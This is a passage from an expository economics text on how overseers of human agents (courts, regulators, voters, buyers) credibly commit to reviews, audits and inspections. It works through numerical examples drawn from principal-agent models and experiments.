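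| Worth of the agent's favourite to the overseer | Overseer's cost of investigating | Overseer informed | Agent informed | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | normal | 43% | 34% | 13.2 |
| 25 | doubled | 18% | 49% | 13.9 |
| 10 | normal | 55% | 27% | 10.2 |
| 10 | doubled | 26% | 45% | 7.7 |

When the two sides' aims are close, the overseer does better if its own investigations are harder. If the agent's effort had stayed the same, the added difficulty would have cut the overseer's payoff from 13.2 to 10.9. But the agent works harder because it is less likely to be overruled, and what it finds is nearly as good for the overseer as the overseer's own choice. When their aims are far apart, the agent also works harder, but its discoveries are worth too little to the overseer to make up for the loss of control.

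### Why being busy is credible

If the overseer could commit in advance to how much it investigates, and the agent's favourite were worth 25 to it, the overseer's payoff would be 15 − 10E², where E is its chance of being informed. It would therefore do best to promise not to investigate, and the agent would then be informed 60% of the time. But if the agent worked that hard, the overseer could raise its payoff from 15 to 17.25 by secretly investigating enough to have a 30% chance of being informed. Without commitment, the agent expects this and doesn't believe the promise.

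Having too much other work can substitute for an overseer's promise not to overturn decisions. In a version of their model where one overseer supervises many agents, Aghion and Tirole find that the best number of agents always leaves the overseer overloaded, meaning that adding another agent would lose money if the agents' behaviour stayed the same. They remark that the overseer would do even better by committing to play golf, but that this commitment isn't credible because the overseer could always return to the office and investigate.

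The overseer can also give the agent formal authority, which removes the overseer's power to overrule the agent. In the numerical case, if the overseer's favourite is worth 25 to the agent, this raises the agent's chance of being informed from 34% to 43% and the overseer's payoff from 13.2 to 13.7. But if each side's favourite is worth only 10 to the other, giving the agent formal authority reduces the overseer's payoff from 10.2 to 7.3.

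An agent who fears being overruled may also withhold information that would help the overseer investigate. In the first row of the table, the agent's favourite is worth 30 to it, and it has a 34% chance of getting that favourite if the overseer learns nothing. It will therefore help the overseer only if the overseer's favourite is worth more than about 10 to it.

### Overruled in the laboratory

The payoffs and costs in this example come from an experiment with students in Zurich. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) showed pairs of participants 36 cards representing projects, 35 of them face down. One participant had the right to choose the card and could hand that right to the other before both decided how hard to search.

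Participants who kept the right to choose and learned what the cards were worth picked their own favourite every time, so a promise not to overrule would have been worth little. The discouraging effect was also stronger than the theory predicts. Depending on the version of the game, 30% to 50% of those without the right made no effort, although a small effort cost almost nothing. Those with the right searched harder than the theory predicts, which made overruling more likely.

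Participants handed over the right only about 40% of the time when doing so would have raised their expected earnings. Fehr and colleagues think people dislike being overruled, apart from the money they lose. Participants who had given up the right and then been overruled were less likely to give it up in the next round than those who had learned nothing, even though both groups had earned the same from the project.

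*Monitored by your friends, not your foes* (Dominguez Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens, 2014) reports another experiment, in which a manager chose whether to monitor a worker who could gather information about investments. Monitoring let the manager use what the worker found but gave the worker less reason to look. The results supported the prediction that the best amount of monitoring doesn't simply rise or fall as the two sides' interests become more aligned.

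### Deferring without a promise

Sometimes an overseer will defer to an agent even though nothing binds it to. *Delegation without Commitment* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2017) studies an agent who rules on claims and an overseer who can reverse the rulings, much as an appeals court reviews a trial court. Each claim involves two facts, x and y, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both parties see x, which might represent the text of a contract, but only the agent sees y, which might represent how believable a witness was.

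The overseer wants to accept a claim if x + y is more than 1. A biased agent trusts only what it alone can see, so it wants to accept a claim if y is more than 0.5. For both, a wrong ruling is worse the further the claim is from the borderline.

Suppose x is 0.4. The overseer would reject the claim based on x alone. But if a biased agent accepts it, the overseer can infer that y is between 0.5 and 1. In the overseer's view, the ruling is wrong only if y is below 0.6, which happens one time in five, and then by at most 0.1. Reversing it would be a mistake the other four times, by as much as 0.4. The overseer therefore upholds the ruling.

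Even an overseer who is certain that the agent is biased upholds every ruling when x is between 0.25 and 0.75. If there is a 75% chance that the agent shares the overseer's view, this range widens to about 0.17 to 0.83.

Outside the range, the overseer relies more on what it can see. If x is 0.1, it wants to accept the claim only if y is above 0.9, and it would reverse an agent who accepted everything above 0.5. The agent therefore accepts only claims with y above 0.8, which leaves the overseer indifferent between upholding and reversing an acceptance. The overseer reverses some of the acceptances but none of the rejections. With a reversal penalty of 0.3, it reverses half of the acceptances, including some that it would uphold if it could see y.

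An agent who expects to bring more claims before the same overseer has a further reason for restraint. In a version with two claims, the overseer learns after the first whether the final ruling was right. If this exposes the agent's bias, the overseer defers less on the second claim. A biased agent therefore rules as the overseer would like when x is close to 0.5, because the two barely disagree there and the agent gives up little. The overseer can then defer over a wider range on the first claim than if there were only one.

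How well the overseer does also depends on the kind of disagreement. *A Theory of Claim Resolution* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2019) compares an agent who relies too heavily on its own information with one who accepts too many claims of every kind. If both disagree with the overseer equally often, the overseer can do better with the first. That agent disagrees most when x is near 0 or 1, where the overseer can judge the claim fairly well without help.

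Deferring is in the overseer's interest here because it can't learn y before it decides. Aghion and Tirole's overseer can investigate, and it can't be trusted to defer once it knows the answer. Procedural review protects the agent similarly, by keeping the overseer from judging the decision itself. But Baker and Kornhauser's agent learns y without effort, so their model doesn't show how hard an agent would work to learn it.

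### Making decisions harder to adopt

An overseer can also make a new decision harder to adopt, for example by requiring a long record or letting a rule wait months for review. Stephenson, in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (2007), calls this burden the enactment cost. He finds that it can lead an agency to learn either more or less, depending on what the agency would do if it learned nothing.

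Suppose a rule is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, for an average of 2. The agency can do research to learn which it is with probability p, at a cost of 5p². The overseer values the rule exactly as the agency does but doesn't bear the cost of research or enactment.

| Enactment cost | If the agency learns nothing, it | Chance that the agency learns the rule's value | Average worth to the overseer |
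|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | adopts the rule | 30% | 2.90 |
| 1 | adopts the rule | 35% | 3.05 |
| 3 | keeps the status quo | 35% | 1.75 |
| 6 | keeps the status quo | 20% | 1.00 |

With no enactment cost, an agency that learns nothing adopts the rule and expects to gain 2. Research helps by showing the agency when not to adopt it. Adding a cost of 1 makes a mistaken adoption worse for the agency, so it does more research. If the cost is above 2, an agency that learns nothing keeps the status quo, and research helps only by revealing a rule worth adopting. The higher the cost, the less the agency gains from such a rule, so it does less research.

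Research is most valuable to the agency when it would otherwise be indifferent between adopting the rule and not adopting it, which happens here at a cost of 2. The overseer's payoff is highest, about 3.2, when the cost is just below 2. Just above 2, the payoff drops to about 2.0 because an uninformed agency no longer adopts a rule that is good on average.

Stephenson applies the same reasoning to search warrants. If police officers would search a house even without further evidence, a more burdensome warrant application encourages them to investigate first. But officers who would search only if they found more evidence have less reason to look for it when the application is more burdensome.

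In this model the overseer sets the cost in advance and can commit not to overturn the agency's decision afterwards. Stephenson acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. Without it, the overseer might still overturn the rule after the agency had done its research, so the research would be worth less to the agency.

### How the two failures differ

The effect of raising the agent's gain from success depends on whether the overseer can't credibly threaten to reject poor work or can't credibly promise to accept good work. For the agent with the careless report, raising the gain from 5 to 6 would change nothing, because the overseer accepts careless work anyway. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent gets its favourite project only if it makes a discovery, and the overseer may then take the decision away. But a larger gain makes the agent more likely to be informed. In the first row of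 the table for that model, raising the gain from 30 to 36 would raise that chance from 34% to 45%.

Making the overseer better informed also has opposite effects in the two models. Lowering the cost of checks reduced shirking in the inspection game. But if the busy overseer in the second row of Aghion and Tirole's table could investigate at half the cost, the agent's chance of being informed would fall from 49% to 34%. Aghion and Tirole themselves contrast their model with ones about tax cheating or embezzlement, where both sides know in advance which actions are wrong.

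A better fallback would likewise make the threat to reject a careless report credible but undermine a promise to accept good work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed overseer has no alternative to the agent's project, so the agent knows it will be approved. An overseer that has found a project worth 30 to it will reject one worth 25. Agents who give up under perfect scepticism have a similar reason not to work, though they lose the decision because of the overseer's high standard rather than its knowledge.

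### One reviewer for two jobs

A stricter reviewer can therefore solve one problem while causing the other. Suppose the agent with the careless report also has the job of looking for new projects. Searching costs it 2 and succeeds half the time. Half the projects it finds are worth 4 to the principal and half are worth 9, and the agent can't tell beforehand which kind it will find. It gains 5 from any project that goes ahead. If there is no project, the principal keeps the status quo, which is worth 3.

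The principal can appoint a reviewer who also values the fallback at 3 in both jobs, or a stricter one who values it at 5.

| Reviewer's value for the fallback | The agent's report | Worth to the principal | Does the agent search? | Average worth to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | careless | 4 | yes | 4.75 |
| 5 | careful | 9 | no | 3.00 |

The stricter reviewer gets careful reports because it would reject careless ones, but it would also reject the projects worth 4. The agent would then have a one-in-four chance of getting a project through, for an average gain of 1.25. Since a search costs 2, the agent wouldn't search, and the principal would also lose the projects worth 9, which the stricter reviewer would have accepted. With the stricter reviewer, the principal gains 5 on each report and loses 1.75 on each search the agent no longer makes, so the principal is better off with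 the lenient reviewer if the job involves three or more searches per report.

The stricter reviewer would be better off if it could promise to accept every project. The agent would then search, and the reviewer would get 5.75 on average by its own valuation, instead of 5. Without a binding promise, the reviewer would reject a project worth 4 because it prefers the fallback, so the agent doesn't search.

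## Changing penalties, motivation and the fallback

Besides choosing a stricter or more lenient reviewer, a principal can change what the agent and the overseer stand to lose. Three such changes leave the overseer free to decide: a higher reversal penalty, an agent that cares more about the outcome, and a better fallback. The table shows how each affects the agent's investment in the running example, where the overseer is at −1. A 0 means the agent gives up and the overseer overturns its decision.

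| Agent's ideal point (a) | Starting point (F = 4, p = 0) | Penalty of 1.4 | Motivation up by an eighth | Better fallback (F = 2) | Better fallback and penalty of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A higher penalty for being overturned

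The reversal penalty, p, isn't part of the overseer's rule, so raising it doesn't make the overseer any stricter. It only raises the most that an agent would invest to escape reversal, which becomes

0.1 + √(0.01 + (a² + p)/3)

Even an enormous penalty wouldn't change what the agent at −1 does, because the overseer upholds its work at any capacity. The agent at 0.5 already meets the threshold and has no reason to go beyond it.

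Only agents between 0.89 and 1 respond to the penalty. They could satisfy the overseer but would rather give up. At 0.95, a penalty of about 0.31 is enough to make the agent satisfy the overseer instead. At 1, the overseer demands full capacity, which leaves the agent with a loss of 6.4. The loss under the fallback is 5, so the penalty has to be 1.4. Beyond 1, no capacity satisfies the overseer, and the penalty only makes the agent worse off.

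The principal gains from this, but the overseer doesn't. With the agent at 0.95, the principal's loss falls from 4 to 2.10, while the overseer's loss stays at 5. So a court has no particular reason to make its reversals more humiliating. An agency's political superiors may have a reason to do so, and they also have more control over careers and budgets.

However, a penalty for reversal has no effect if the agent can avoid review altogether. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, an agency can do this by not regulating. With a penalty of 1.4, the agent at 0.95 loses 5.21 if it meets the threshold and 6.30 if the overseer overturns its decision. If it can submit nothing and leave the fallback in place, it loses only 4.90, so it submits nothing. The penalty therefore has to be combined with a duty to act. In the US, private parties can sue to force an agency to regulate, but Bueno de Mesquita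 and Stephenson note that they rarely succeed.

Dismissal is an obvious penalty, but it can discourage officials from developing expertise. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2004) model officials who can invest in expertise that is useful mainly in their current job. They find that, under certain conditions, job protection encourages this investment. An official who could be dismissed after one reversal would have less reason to spend years learning about ozone, for example.

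### An agent that cares more about the outcome

In the motivation column, the agent puts a weight of 1.125 on policy instead of 1. This changes its choices just as lowering the cost of capacity from 5.4 to 4.8 per unit would, and it doubles the agent's unconstrained investment from 0.1 to 0.2.

Unlike the penalty, motivation can influence the agent at −1. This agent invests for its own reasons, and greater motivation strengthens them, so the overseer's loss falls from 3.43 to 2.92. The agent at 0.5 is less averse to investing than before, but it still invests exactly 0.24 because the overseer asks for no more.

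Motivation also determines which agents the overseer can influence. If agents put a weight of only two-thirds on policy, every agent between 0 and 1 would rather give up than meet the threshold. At a weight of 1, the threshold determines the investment of agents between 0.25 and 0.89, and at 1.125, of those between about 0.44 and 0.97. The upper limit rises because agents will do more to keep the decision, and the lower limit rises because more agents do enough without any threat. If the weight doubled to 2, motivation would replace most of the oversight, because agents would invest 0.55 unprompted and the threshold would matter only above 0.84.

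A principal that can't find a keener agent could pay part of the cost of capacity, provided it can see how much capacity the agent has. A subsidy of 0.6 per unit would lower the cost to 4.8. For the agent at −1, the subsidy would total 0.12 and reduce the principal's loss by 0.51. For the agent at 0.5, it would total 0.14 and gain the principal nothing, since that agent would invest 0.24 anyway. Extra money for staff is therefore most useful where the overseer's threat is either empty or so demanding that the agent gives up.

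### Why a better fallback may need a penalty

When the fallback has a variance of 4, the overseer at −1 can't credibly threaten to overturn the decisions of an agent that shares its aims. Reducing the variance to 2 makes the threat credible, because the overseer then loses 3 by overturning and 4 by upholding work the agent hasn't invested in. The overseer therefore requires a capacity of about 0.18, but the agent responds by investing nothing.

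| Change | The agent at −1 invests | Agent's loss | Overseer's loss | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a penalty of 1.4 alone | 0.10 | 3.97 | 3.43 | 4.43 |
| Better fallback alone | 0 (overturned) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Better fallback and a penalty of 1.4 | 0.18 | 3.99 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

At the threshold, the overseer is indifferent between the agent's work and the fallback. An agent with the same aims is also indifferent on policy grounds, since each of them loses 3 either way. But the capacity reduces the agent's payoff by a further 0.99, so the agent would rather let the overseer overturn its decision, however good the fallback is. A reversal penalty of at least 0.99 offsets this loss.

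Here neither change works without the other. With the penalty alone, the agent would mind being overturned, but it knows the overseer won't overturn its decisions. The better fallback makes the overseer willing to overturn them, but without the penalty the agent doesn't mind.

In the careless report example, a better fallback worked by itself because the agent got nothing if the overseer rejected the report. A better fallback can also work by itself on an agent that dislikes the fallback more than the overseer does. The agent at −1.6 raises its investment from 0.10 to 0.26 without any penalty, because it loses 4.05 by complying, which is less than the 4.56 it would lose under the fallback.

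The last row of the table shows why effort shouldn't be the goal. Adding the penalty gets the agent to work again, but nobody is better off. The overseer still loses 3, and the agent loses 0.99 more. The principal's loss doubles from 2 to 4 because the principal much prefers the fallback's target to the agent's. If the fallback is that good, the principal should just use it. The extra effort makes more sense when the fallback can't cover every case, as with a small team that could redo any one of the agent's decisions but not all of them.

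A better fallback can also end useful work. The agent at 0.5 invested 0.24 when F was 4, but when F is 2 it can't satisfy the overseer even at full capacity. The principal is still better off in this example, with a loss of 2 instead of 3, though this comparison leaves out whatever it took to improve the fallback.

### Why voters can be stricter than courts

Elections can provide both the fallback and the penalty. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's comparison, voters can be as strict as they like because an equally good challenger is available, and an incumbent who doesn't meet their standard loses the job.

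*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) presents the classic model. In each term, the incumbent privately learns how favourable conditions are and then chooses how hard to work. Voters see only the result, effort multiplied by conditions, and re-elect the incumbent if the result reaches a standard they have set. All politicians in the model are identical.

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment that shares Ferejohn's title, explain that voters in this model are willing to carry out any standard. By the time of the election, the incumbent has already performed, the replacement would be no better or worse, and departing from the standard would not change how future politicians behave. Voters therefore have no reason to depart from it, and they can get everything that a binding commitment would give them.

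Gieczewski and Li also show that voters do better with a standard that becomes more lenient, because the prospect of easier re-elections later makes incumbents work harder now. This corrects Ferejohn's conclusion that voters should apply the same standard in every term. In one version of the model, the incumbent's chance of re-election starts at 50% and rises towards about 68%.

All this depends on voters being exactly indifferent between the incumbent and a newcomer. If replacing an incumbent had even a slight downside for voters, and everyone expected a newcomer to behave the same way, voters would keep every incumbent. Their threat to remove incumbents who fall short of their standard would then be no more credible than the overseer's threat to reject the careless report.

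Differences between candidates cause a similar problem. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) studies politicians of high or low ability who serve for at most two terms. Nobody makes more than the minimum effort in the final term, so the voter picks whoever is more likely to have high ability. The voter won't dismiss an incumbent who seems more able than the challenger, even to punish low effort. Incumbents still have a reason to work, because good results make them look able, but the voter can no longer freely choose the standard for re-election.

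Effort can make it harder for the voter to tell an able politician from a weak one. Suppose that with little effort an able politician delivers 6 and a weak one delivers 2, while with great effort they deliver 9 and 8. Great effort gives the voter more today, but it narrows the gap between them from 4 to 1, so the voter is more likely to keep a weak politician. Ashworth and colleagues show that voters can be worse off overall when effort makes up for a lack of ability in this way.

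The quality of the fallback may depend on how politicians behave. In *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025), some politicians always work and the rest shirk when it suits them. Voters can replace an incumbent only with a random newcomer. If reliable politicians are scarce and conditions are too poor to keep the others working all the time, a newcomer will almost certainly shirk, which makes voters reluctant to replace anyone. In this model, the poor fallback delays discipline but doesn't prevent it. Each shirker's record eventually becomes so bad that even a newcomer looks preferable, and voters end up with a reliable politician whom they keep for good.

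A court reviewing a single rule can't wait for a long record to build up. A government department that buys the same service from two equally good suppliers is more like Ferejohn's voters.

### Where a better fallback could come from

Hirsch and Shotts (2018), in *Policy-Development Monopolies*, consider a decision maker who depends on one skilled party, such as an agency or a well-funded interest group, for good proposals. Besides handing the decision to someone with opposing views, they suggest the decision maker could develop policies in-house or encourage rivals to compete. MacBride (2014), in *Ken Shotts*, illustrates both with the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy's military chiefs recommended bombing and invading Cuba, but he also sought advice from a committee of his own and from his brother and the defence secretary. The resulting plan combined a blockade with diplomacy.

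Many overseers have let their alternatives disappear. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, many US government agencies have relied on outside firms for so long that they can't function without them. An agency like that has little choice but to accept a contractor's mediocre work.

Shotts told MacBride that the way to restrain such a monopolist is to threaten "an outcome she dislikes". Lowering the fallback's variance does this poorly, because the agent also prefers lower variance. Moving the fallback towards the overseer works better. Suppose its variance stays at 4 but its outcomes centre on −0.5 instead of 0. The overseer at −1 now likes it more and the agent at 0.5 likes it less. The agent raises its investment from 0.24 to 0.42 without any penalty, and the principal's loss falls from 3 to 2.25. The move does not help restrain an agent at −1, who likes the new fallback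 as much as the overseer does.

When the overseer can see the decision itself, a fallback closer to the overseer's ideal also limits drift. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* restates Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model, in which a legislature proposes a policy and an executive can only accept or veto it.

Suppose the status quo is 0 and the executive wants 1. The executive will accept anything up to 2, which is as far from 1 as the status quo is, so a legislature that wants 5 proposes 2. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) calls the range beyond that point the "conflict region", where only the proposer gains. If the status quo were 0.5, the legislature could get no more than 1.5.

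Someone also has to pay for a better fallback. If improving it took the same kind of capacity as the agent's work, at the same 5.4 per unit, reducing its variance from 4 to 2 would cost about 2.28. With the agent at −1 and no penalty, this would gain the overseer only 0.43 per decision and the principal 2.43. An overseer spending its own budget would therefore not build the fallback for a single decision, and a principal paying for it would gain only slightly more than the cost. The investment is easier to justify if the fallback can serve many decisions, as a permanent team of analysts might.

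## Ways to bind the overseer

Penalties, motivation and better fallbacks change what the parties want, but they leave the overseer free to decide. Other devices are meant to hold the overseer to a plan that it would later prefer to drop. Most of them limit what it can decide or what it knows.

### Paying someone else to keep the promise

A tax office can publish how many audits it makes, but outsiders can't easily check how it chooses them. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) models a government that can commit only to totals of this kind, not to the detailed use of its audit budget. Committing to the totals achieves what full commitment would if the government delegates the audit decisions to a manager whose pay depends on those totals, but not if it makes the decisions itself.

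The same totals can achieve more in a manager's contract than in a public promise. Suppose that 100 small traders each owe 5 in tax and could hide it. If an audit catches one hiding it, the trader pays the 5 and loses another 5 through a temporary closure, which brings the government nothing. Small traders therefore stay honest if the chance of an audit is above one half. Another 100 traders are large and never cheat, but one in ten makes an innocent mistake that costs the government 20, so auditing a large trader brings in 2 on average.

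The government has promised 60 audits. It could keep every small trader honest by auditing 51 of them, but audits of honest traders bring in nothing, so it would rather audit the large ones. The small traders know this, and in equilibrium 40% of them cheat. At that rate an audit of either kind brings in 2, and the government audits 50 small traders and 10 large ones. Twenty cheats go undetected, which costs the government 100.

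Now suppose a manager earns a fixed fee per audit, for up to 60 audits, whatever they find. This manager doesn't care whom to audit, so is willing to follow a plan with 51 audits of small traders and nine of large ones. Nobody cheats under this plan, and the government saves the 100 but gives up one audit of a large trader, worth 2. Auditors who want to catch as many cheats as possible, as the Italian labour-tax auditors seemed to, would not stick to such a plan.

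The manager's indifference is also a weakness. If small traders keep messier books, a manager on a flat fee will prefer the large ones.

A bigger difficulty is that the government might not keep to the pay scheme. Once the returns are in and everyone has been honest, moving the 51 audits to large traders would bring in 102. The government could offer the manager a share of that to move them, and both would gain. Small traders who expect such a side deal will cheat as before, and publishing the contract doesn't reassure them if the two sides can quietly amend it. Delegation therefore replaces a promise about audits with a promise about pay. The promise about pay is easier to keep if a statute fixes the pay, or if the government and the manager have such different information that they would struggle to agree on the price of a change.

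*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) favors separating the planning of inspections from their execution over outsourcing oversight altogether, because an outside agency would be just as tempted to skip inspections that cost it money. German banking supervision is split this way. The European Central Bank or BaFin, the federal supervisor, schedules bank audits, and the Bundesbank, the national central bank, carries them out. Because the Bundesbank bears the cost, the planner has no reason to skip a visit. This works only as long as the Bundesbank can't persuade the planner to schedule fewer audits to spare its staff.

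### A go-between who recommends audits

Khalil's principal, who can't commit to audits, has to tolerate some lying. *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich, 2015) shows that the principal can do better by dealing with the agent through a mediator.

In the earlier example, agents' costs are 1 or 2 per unit, an audit costs 4, and catching a low-cost agent on an order of 10 units brings in 20. Suppose half the agents are low-cost, and the principal wants small orders of 10 units from the high-cost agents and large orders from the low-cost ones. If the agents deal with the principal directly, a quarter of the low-cost agents lie and the principal audits half of the small orders. One in five of those audits finds a low-cost agent, so an audit brings in 4 on average, which just covers its cost.

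| | Large order | Small order, audited | Small order, not audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost agents, dealing directly | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Low-cost agents, with a mediator | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| High-cost agents, either way | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The waste appears at the end of the first row, where one low-cost agent in eight lies, escapes an audit and fills a small order, although it could have filled a large one cheaply.

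With a mediator, each agent reports its costs in confidence. The mediator assigns orders at random, using the odds in the last two rows, and tells the principal which small orders to audit. The principal follows this advice because one in five of those orders still comes from a low-cost agent. Low-cost agents tell the truth because claiming high costs would raise their chance of an audit from one in eight to one in two. The principal has to pay them about 1.43 above cost on large orders, but the total is no more than successful liars used to gain, and the principal now gets more large orders.

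Under this scheme, the principal penalizes even some low-cost agents who told the truth. The penalty still deters lying, because an agent is more likely to face it after claiming high costs.

The principal must not learn what the agent reported until after the audit. If it knew that the agent had reported high costs, it would expect an audit to find nothing and would skip it. Pollrich suggests that consultants could negotiate the contract and later advise the principal on whether to audit. They would have to stick to the agreed audit odds and keep the agent's report secret from the principal, which is hard for consultants who want the principal to hire them again.

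Even a perfect mediator doesn't replace full commitment. In one of Pollrich's numerical examples, a principal with full commitment would use audits as soon as the penalty exceeded the cost of an audit, but with a mediator, audits become worthwhile only when the penalty is about 7.6 times that cost. Still, Pollrich's result raises a doubt about the case for independent auditors. Models that favour such auditors, including Melumad and Mookherjee's, compare them with a principal who uses only simple contracts, so some of the apparent benefit may come from that restriction.

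### Milder penalties and less reliable audits

If the principal can commit to audits, the standard advice, from Baron and Besanko (1984), is to set each penalty either at zero or as high as possible. A bigger penalty deters equally well with fewer audits. A principal that can't commit also needs penalties to make its own audits worth carrying out. Pollrich (2015), in *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment*, finds that moderate penalties can do this better.

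In the example with large and small orders, suppose the contract makes an honest high-cost agent pay 4 if the principal audits it. The principal then recovers the cost of the audit whatever it finds, so it is willing to audit even when nobody lies. If it audits one small order in ten, high-cost agents need an extra 0.4 on the price to make up for the risk of paying 4. A low-cost agent that lied would collect the extra 0.4 but lose 2 on average in penalties, so the principal can pay honest low-cost agents 1.6 less than it would without audits. Half the agents are of each kind, so averaged over all agents, the principal gains 0.8 from the low-cost ones and loses 0.2 on the high-cost ones.

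An unreliable audit has the same effect. If it wrongly identifies one honest agent in five as a liar, and the penalty is 20, auditing an honest agent again brings in 4 on average. (In Pollrich's text, this value is the chance of a correct result, but the proof works only if it is the chance of a mistake.) In Pollrich's numerical example, either device makes audits worthwhile once the penalty is twice the cost of an audit, instead of 7.6 times.

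Both devices require the contract to match the principal's cost closely. Achim and Knoepfle raise this objection to reimbursing an overseer for its inspections, since the overseer still skips them if the payment is too low and inspects too often if it is too high. In the example, a charge of 3 would produce no audits of honest agents, and a charge of 5 would make the principal want to audit every small order. An overseer that gains from mistaken findings also has little reason to make its audits more accurate.

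### Keeping at arm's length

A principal that learns why a result was poor may find a good reason to forgive it. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) showed that cheaper information about an agent's performance can therefore make it harder for the principal to commit to threats, and so weaken the agent's incentives.

Suppose a buyer hires a contractor, and half of all contractors are able. An able contractor delivers on time 90% of the time if it makes an effort and 40% of the time if it doesn't. The others deliver on time 20% of the time whatever they do. On-time delivery is worth 10 to the buyer. Afterwards, the buyer can keep the contractor or replace it with one of unknown ability. Keeping an able contractor is worth 8 to the buyer, keeping a less able one is worth 2, and a replacement is worth 5. Staying on is worth 6 to the contractor, and effort reduces an able contractor's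 payoff by 2.

A buyer that sees only the delivery date replaces every late contractor, because most late contractors lack ability. Able contractors then make an effort, since it raises their chance of staying from 40% to 90%. A buyer that also learns who is able will keep the able contractors even when they are late, so they stop making an effort.

| What the buyer learns | Punctual deliveries | Worth of this delivery | Worth of the contractor it ends up with | Total |
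|---|---|---|---|---|
| the delivery date | 55% | 5.50 | 6.05 | 11.55 |
| the delivery date and the contractor's ability | 30% | 3.00 | 6.50 | 9.50 |

The extra information helps the buyer choose whom to keep, but the buyer loses more from late deliveries. In the inspection game, cheaper checks reduced shirking because they revealed whether the agent had worked. Here the cheaper information is about ability, which gives the buyer a reason to overlook shirking.

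As with procedural review, the buyer's ignorance has to be real. If investigating a contractor cost the buyer 1.5, it would never be worth doing, and the threat would stay credible. But an able contractor that has delivered late would hand over its record for free, so the buyer must be unable to learn about the contractor even when the contractor wants to explain itself. Crémer briefly applies the idea to the theory of the firm. A customer usually learns less about an outside supplier than an employer learns about its staff, so buying from outside may keep some threats credible. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, a later working paper (Crémer, 2009), finds that restricting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

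### A reputation to protect

The overseer of the careless report judged only one report. Suppose instead that there is some chance of another after each report, and that agents take care only as long as the overseer has never accepted careless work. If the overseer rejects a careless report, it gets 3 instead of 4 today, a loss of 1, but 9 instead of 4 on every later report, a gain of 5. It will reject the report if the chance of another is above one in six. The Eighth Circuit seems to have reasoned this way when it worried about what future agencies would do if it excused the FTC.

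Repetition makes the strict standard possible but doesn't guarantee it. If agents expect leniency whatever the overseer does, rejecting one report won't change their minds, so the overseer may as well accept it. Later agents must also be able to see what the overseer did. They can usually find out about a rejection, but they may never learn that the overseer skipped a check.

Achim and Knoepfle study how an overseer can keep up a reputation for checking. Their agent might be a firm that has to keep a safety system working. Shocks hit the system at random, say once a year on average, and its condition changes only then. After a shock, the system works nine times out of ten if the firm is making its best effort and fails if the firm is making none. The firm always knows whether the system is working and reports this to a regulator, who can verify the report only by paying for an inspection.

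Suppose that full effort costs the firm 1 a year, that both sides discount the future at 10% a year, and that the firm can't lose more than 30 because it could shut down instead. In the regulator's best equilibrium, the firm always makes full effort and reports truthfully. The regulator visits after about 2.4 years of unbroken compliance. A firm that admits a failure gets no visits but pays a fine. The fine is small if the firm admits the failure just after a visit, and rises to nearly 14 just before the next visit is due. The firm also pays about 1.6 a year until the system works again. The rising fine removes the temptation to hide a failure and hope to recover before the next visit. Achim and Knoepfle compare this fine to the EPA's practice of reducing penalties for firms that disclose violations early.

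The regulator knows that each visit will find nothing wrong, but it still goes because the firm would immediately notice a missed visit and conclude that oversight had ended. In the model, the firm then quits, which is worse for the regulator than making all the inspections it would have made. Achim and Knoepfle use quitting to represent a messier breakdown in which the firm shirks and the regulator may crack down.

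Random visits would be much cheaper if the regulator could commit to them. With the same numbers, one visit every 14.5 years of compliance would be enough on average, because a visit could come at any moment. But suppose a regulator that can't commit is meant to pick a random date between one and five years away. If it picks an early date, it can put the visit off, and the firm can't tell the delay from a late pick. The regulator will visit early only if the later consequences of waiting are bad enough for it to cancel what it saves. It is then no better off than if it always visited on the earliest date, which the firm could predict.

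Predictable visits work only if the state of the system on the day of the visit reveals something about the firm's effort over the preceding years. If shocks came every day, a firm could shirk for two years and start working a week before the visit, so the regulator would have to inspect almost continuously. If shocks were very rare, effort would hardly affect the system, and inspections would again have to be very frequent.

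Achim and Knoepfle illustrate the danger of lapsed oversight with the Boeing 737 MAX. From the early 2000s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, saved money by trusting manufacturers to certify more of their own work, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation put much of the blame on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The case fits the idea that agents respond when the overseer's vigilance lapses. It fits less well with the idea that the prospect of such a response keeps the overseer vigilant, because Boeing didn't quit when the checks stopped, and the damage came more than a decade after the savings began. Officials who expect to have left by then have little reason to protect the agency's reputation.

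A regulator might still get the benefits of random visits with outside help. An earlier version of the paper, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), *Relational Enforcement*, considers letting a public random event set the dates, so that the firm could see whether the regulator had kept to them. The regulator and the firm could also randomize the dates together, but Wagner and Knoepfle find this implausible when the two deal at arm's length. An impartial third party who schedules the visits seems more realistic to them.

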